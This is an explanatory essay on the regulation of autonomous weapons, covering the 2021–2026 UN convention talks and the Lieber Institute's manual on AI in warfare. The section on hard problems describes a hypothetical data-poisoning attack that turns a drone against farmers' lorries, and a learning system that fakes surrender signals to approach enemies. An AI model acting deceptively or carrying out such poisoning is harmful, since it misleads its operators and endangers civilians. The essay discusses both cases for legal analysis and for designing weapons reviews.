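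Reeves and colleagues conceded in footnote 60 that Watts's cases differ from autonomous weapons in two ways. Most of his cases were attempts to ban a weapon completely, as with napalm, whereas they expected a legal framework for autonomous weapons. His cases were also mostly single weapons, while autonomous weapons could include aircraft, drones and missile defences. They cited John Lewis, who argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons were suited to regulation. A state that would never give up an effective weapon might still accept rules on where and how to use it, so a history of failed bans is a poor guide to the prospects of a framework. States might also be ready to restrict drones that hunt people while leaving missile defences alone, which a single verdict on "autonomous weapons" could obscure.

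### What happened in Geneva

The convention's sixth review conference, in December 2021, was an early test of the forecast. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the conference ended without progress after Japan, the United States and other countries blocked moves towards binding rules.

At the UN General Assembly, by contrast, resolutions on autonomous weapons have had wide support. In December 2024, 166 states backed one and only Russia, North Korea and Belarus opposed it. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported 156 votes in favour of the following year's resolution, and Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, put the figure at 163 on 29 October 2026.

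Fewer states support measures that would commit them to more. A resolution of this kind binds nobody, so states risk little by voting for it. In November 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted fewer states in favour of a binding instrument. In August, the campaign had put the number ready to start negotiating at just over 70, of which 66 were parties to the convention, up from the 42 that had declared themselves ready in September 2025.

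The expert group's text lost several provisions on its last day. Russia and the United States forced out a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). A fuller summary by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), lists two more deleted requirements: that the weapons work predictably and reliably, and that states consider ethics when using them. Both powers brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Austria later complained that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still judged the remaining text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

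Some of the deleted provisions resembled ones in the Pentagon's 2023 directive. This counts against the idea that wording rooted in existing rules will win the widest agreement. The United States may have wanted to avoid constraints because it was rewriting the directive. Or it may accept a standard as its own policy, which it can change, but not as a commitment that other governments can hold it to.

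The seventh review conference met in November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations, and a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the fullest account of the last night. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and some of his details about the closed talks are second-hand. He writes that at about two in the morning, the draft's instruction to states was still to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

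States agreed to develop an instrument by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that his disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

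Reeves and colleagues have so far been right that a binding treaty was unlikely. But the six factors explain little of this, because the weapons had the same traits for the 98 states that wanted binding rules as for the few that did not. The opposition of major powers, which the paper also stressed, explains much more when combined with the convention's consensus rule, which lets any of its 128 parties block an agreement. Under majority voting, negotiations would very probably have begun.

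Reeves and colleagues ended by suggesting that the outlook for a treaty might change if a military used autonomous weapons illegally, an armed group acquired them, or well-known companies and people, such as Google and Elon Musk, objected publicly. Google has since dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, in February 2025. A year later Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the Geneva talks, observed that autonomous weapons were at the centre of public attention in the weeks before the expert group met in March.

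The United States did not soften its position in September or November despite the attention. Anthropic's objection was also narrower than the campaigners'. The company said current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons, but did not rule out that they might one day be needed for national defence. A government can accept that as a reason to wait for better technology without wanting a treaty.

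Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention, as Løvold thinks they now must. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks that required consensus had disappointed them. Both treaties came into force without the United States. Russia has said that taking autonomous weapons to another forum would be counterproductive, but it could not veto the result. Members would, however, be giving up weapons that Russia kept, which would be a serious disadvantage for its neighbours. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

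## The Lieber Institute's work on military AI

Reeves and his co-authors thought existing law might well be adequate for autonomous weapons if states interpreted and applied it properly. Much of that interpretation doesn't exist yet. The Lieber Institute, which Reeves helped found, is trying to supply some of it in a manual on AI in warfare.

### The institute and its publications

West Point created the Lieber Institute in 2016 to study how the law of armed conflict applies to current and future wars. The name comes from the Lieber Code, the Union army's 1863 orders on the conduct of war, which influenced later treaties, including the Hague rules. Reeves co-directed the institute before he became dean, and according to the Lieber Institute's *Reeves Appointed Dean of West Point* (2021), he was also the first co-editor-in-chief of its online publication, *Articles of War*.

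*Articles of War* publishes short legal analyses and has no editorial line, so its contributors often disagree with Reeves and with each other. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, called for a binding treaty in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), though he thought the major powers would prevent one. A month later Megan Ezekannagha wrote about AI that helps the US Army fire back at enemy artillery. In a passage quoted in the Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* (2026), she concluded that such systems "do not change what the law demands". They disagree partly because they considered different cases. A gun that has just fired is plainly a military objective, whereas Mako was worried about whether machines could tell fighters from civilians in a city.

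The institute's book series with Oxford University Press, *Lieber Studies*, is based on a workshop it holds each autumn. The second volume, *The Impact of Emerging Technologies on the Law of Armed Conflict*, appeared in 2019. Ronald Alcala, who wrote the 2021 paper with Reeves, edited the volume with Eric Talbot Jensen. The Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Volume 2* (2019) lists Reeves as a managing editor.

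The Lieber Institute's *Volume 2 Chapter Abstracts* show that the twelve chapters take no common position. Rebecca Crootof compares early bans with waiting and with regulating in advance. The contributors differ most over precautions in attack, which the law requires only where they are feasible. Jensen and Alan Hickey argue that better technology makes more precautions feasible, so states should expect more of each other. Peter Margulies describes software that could cancel a strike when civilians unexpectedly appear. Sean Watts, whose six factors Reeves and colleagues used, warns that precautions have military drawbacks and that states should lower public expectations of them.

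This disagreement matters for Reeves's 2013 argument that autonomous weapons might protect civilians. If Jensen and Hickey are right, an army that owns software like Margulies's may have a legal duty to use it whenever feasible. On a narrower view of precautions, the benefit to civilians would depend more on each commander's choices.

### How the AI manual is made

Drafting of the manual began on 15 January 2025. Watts and Michael Schmitt lead the project, and Klaudia Klonowska is its managing director. The Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* does not list Reeves among the project's leaders. The institute expects the work to run into 2027. The National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law, a partner in the project, expects publication in 2028, according to its *CIL Contributes to New West Point Manual on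 International Law*.

The drafters want to give commanders and their lawyers a practical guide to the law as it stands. They take that law from the sources in Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice: treaties, custom and general principles, with court judgments and the writings of leading scholars as secondary aids. If those sources contain no rule on a point, the drafters are not supposed to invent one.

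Partner institutions hold workshops on subjects such as war at sea, cyber operations and state responsibility. In May 2025 one partner held a workshop with AI companies. At a workshop in Singapore in April 2026, Watts explained that subject specialists contribute to the drafts, editors revise them, and a "red team" then looks for weaknesses in the reasoning. Consultation with outside experts and states was still to come. NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop* reports that Watts wanted the text to include a broad range of reasonable legal views instead of promoting one.

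Including several views makes the manual more accurate about unsettled law but less useful to a brigade lawyer who has ten minutes to advise on a strike. If the manual lists some experts who would allow the strike and others who would forbid it, the lawyer still has to choose. Governments can make that choice beforehand in their own military manuals, which bind their soldiers as orders.

### From weapons to advice

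The project began with lethal autonomous weapons and later expanded to other military AI, including decision-support tools. Such a tool might combine drone video with intercepted phone calls and recommend an attack on a particular house. Because a person then decides whether to attack, the tool is not an autonomous weapon under the American definition, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not affect it. Dorsey and Bo observe in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025) that scholars have paid these tools comparatively little attention. Klonowska's doctoral thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), is about them.

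The wider scope makes sense because a person's approval may add very little. Mako cites reports that Israeli operators in Gaza spent an average of 20 seconds approving each AI-generated target. An operator who takes 20 seconds has formally selected the target, but may have thought about it less than a commander who spends an hour planning where to send an autonomous drone.

Pisal Chanty, a speaker in Singapore, argued that the greatest risks often come before anyone uses force. He gave the example of the Cambodia–Thailand border, where software that misread the movement of civilians or soldiers could upset a fragile ceasefire.

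### Four hard problems

Watts told the workshop that the drafters were examining four problems, including how people and machines work together. People tend to trust a computer's recommendation even when they have reasons to doubt it, which is called automation bias. It is unclear how thoroughly the duty to verify targets requires people to check the software's answer.

The opacity of neural networks makes the checking harder. A network's output depends on millions or billions of numerical settings, and even its designers often can't explain why it labelled one vehicle a tank and another a tractor. A commander can know how often the system was right in tests without knowing why it chose a particular target. Investigators have the same difficulty after a mistake.

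The legal status of data is also unsettled. If data is not an "object", as most of the Tallinn experts thought, the ban on attacking civilian objects would not protect a hospital's patient records from deletion. Thanapat Chatinakrob proposed in Singapore that data should have the same protection as physical infrastructure if it serves a comparable function. His test would protect the records if the hospital could not function without them. He acknowledged that data serving both civilians and the armed forces would remain a difficult case, as power grids already are.

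The last problem is that an enemy can exploit vulnerabilities in AI systems. One method is data poisoning, in which someone secretly alters the examples a system learns from. Suppose a country trains a drone to recognise enemy troop carriers, using photographs from many suppliers. A rival's agents add thousands of pictures of a common lorry labelled "enemy troop carrier". The rival hopes the drone will attack the lorries of the country's own army, but farmers drive the same model. The drone passes its weapons review because the reviewers happen not to test it on that lorry. When war breaks out two years later, the drone destroys a lorry full of farm workers.

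The commander who launched the drone has probably not broken the law, since he had no reason to expect the mistake. The rival's responsibility is harder to establish. In wartime, its agents could lawfully try to turn the drone against enemy troops, but they would have to consider the farmers. The agents altered the photographs in peacetime, however, when the rules on attacks did not apply. Samuel White told the workshop that the peacetime rules on sovereignty, intervention and the use of force give only partial guidance on this kind of poisoning. The manual's drafters can set out the competing interpretations, but they can't make the poisoning unlawful if existing law permits it.

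### Responsibility and repeated reviews

Speakers in Singapore disagreed about whether AI leaves a "responsibility gap" when a weapon kills unlawfully. Drexx Laggui presented a fictional case in which an autonomous weapon mistakenly kills civilians within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to review the decision. Laggui argued that investigators could still use the weapon's training data and operating logs to trace responsibility through the people who bought, tested, approved and deployed it. Fan Yang thought that legal frameworks built around human decisions were too weak for such cases, and proposed assessing people and machines together as a single "hybrid" agent.

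Laggui's approach is more practical because a court can punish a person but not a machine. But someone can contribute to a death without being guilty of a crime. A tester who overlooked a fault, for example, may have been careless without intending or foreseeing any harm. Mun-eon Park suggested that people could be liable if they foresaw unlawful harm and went ahead anyway, but he conceded that this would be hard to prove when the system influenced the decision. Where criminal liability fails, he proposed insurance and compensation for victims.

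Dickinson (2018) had suggested another remedy in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a chapter she released before the *Lieber Studies* volume came out. She argued that scholars overlook "administrative accountability", the inquiries, discipline and reforms that armed forces and governments can carry out themselves. In Laggui's case, an inquiry could lead to discipline for the tester and changes to the test without having to prove criminal intent. Dickinson admits that this depends on officials being willing to investigate, and it would do little for victims where they are not.

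The speakers also disagreed about weapons reviews. Anviksha Pachori, who discussed India's growing use of drone swarms, argued that traditional reviews are not enough because autonomous systems keep changing after deployment. She wanted continuous review, with the rules of war built into the design. Chanty thought existing law, including the duty to review weapons, was a sufficient basis for regulating decision-support tools, though he also wanted them tested in the places where armies would use them.

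Article 36 requires states to review a "new" weapon but doesn't specify when a modified weapon becomes new. A state could reasonably treat any update that changes how a drone chooses targets as requiring another review. That would answer much of Pachori's objection for software that changes in separate versions. It would not work for a drone that keeps learning during a mission, since the reviewers would never have a finished version to test. The state would have to switch off the learning before launch or set firm limits on what the drone could learn.

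Dora Velenczei gave an example of what a review might miss. A system that learns by trial and error might start displaying a surrender signal because doing so lets it approach the enemy safely. Attacking under a false signal of surrender is perfidy, a betrayal of trust that the law forbids, yet nobody would have programmed the system to do it. Testing whether the system can recognise a tank would not reveal this behaviour. Velenczei therefore wanted reviewers to examine which signals a system can send and what its training rewards, have a red team try to provoke deception, and require human oversight wherever protected signals are involved.

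### Should experts write the rules down?

Zhixiong Huang told the workshop that existing law was insufficient and that states needed a binding treaty on military AI. A manual can't meet that need because it can only explain the law that states have already made. Critics doubt that the experts who write manuals limit themselves to explaining existing law.

The main argument for expert manuals is that states leave so much unexplained. Schmitt and Watts, in *The Decline of International Humanitarian Law Opinio Juris*, describe states' aversion to expressing *opinio juris*, their belief about what the law requires. In the Lieber Institute's *The Status and Influence of Expert Manuals*, Schmitt adds that government lawyers usually cover too many subjects to master a narrow one. He would prefer states to take the lead, but thinks a varied group of experts who argue over a text for years is the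 best substitute.

His evidence is the two *Tallinn Manuals* on cyber operations, of 2013 and 2017, which he directed and Watts helped to draft. France and Denmark cite the 2017 edition in their military manuals. Schmitt attributes this success partly to timing. The experts started work in 2009, soon after cyber attacks on Estonia and Georgia, when governments urgently needed answers and had almost no scholarship to consult. The text also set out all reasonable views, so most governments could find support for their own. The Dutch government also arranged meetings at which over 50 states and international organisations commented on drafts of the second edition.

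Critics see the same influence as a problem. Liesbeth Lijnzaad, the Dutch foreign ministry's legal adviser until 2017, notes in *Going for a test drive* (2022) that self-appointed groups write most manuals and deny that the rules are binding, but that the texts still become "the norm to argue against". Ingber (2017), in *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace*, warned that expert projects may push the law in directions states don't want, and saw the Dutch meetings as a response to that danger. Tanodomdej (2019), in *The Tallinn Manuals and the Making of the International Law on Cyber Operations*, questioned whether the manuals reflected existing law, because a few Western states had dominated the drafting.

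Schmitt's own account partly supports the critics. *Lex lata comes with a date* quotes him as once describing the *Tallinn Manual* as "a restatement of the law" that "does not make law". But he also credits the manuals with innovative interpretations that states are increasingly accepting, such as treating a computer system's loss of function as damage. States make a new interpretation law by accepting it, but the experts chose which interpretation states would consider. He concedes that groups of experts can be biased or fall into groupthink.

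In *Give Them an Inch, They'll Take a Terabyte*, Barnsby and Reeves (2017) praised the second *Tallinn Manual* but criticized some of its human rights terms as dangerously vague. The manual treats "countering terrorism" as a legitimate reason to monitor online communications, although states have no agreed definition of terrorism. A government could use the phrase to justify spying on almost anyone. Barnsby and Reeves expected state practice to make such terms more precise, and cited published American cyber doctrine as an example. But the states with the most practice may also benefit most from vague terms. The AI manual could have the same problem with phrases such as "appropriate levels of human judgment".

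The AI manual also comes at a less favourable time than the first *Tallinn Manual*, because governments have been debating autonomous weapons for more than a decade and many already have positions to defend. Some may be suspicious of a manual produced at an American military academy, even though the institute's publications are unofficial. Most of its partners are American or European, but the Singapore workshop brought in lawyers and officers from Southeast Asia, who urged the drafters to include their region's practice. Colonel Bagus Jatmiko pointed out that many countries there buy AI instead of developing it, and can't fully check whether a system trained on foreign data will recognise local fishing boats as civilian. Rules on testing and disclosure would matter more to those countries than to the United States, so the countries' influence on the final text will be a good measure of the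 consultation.
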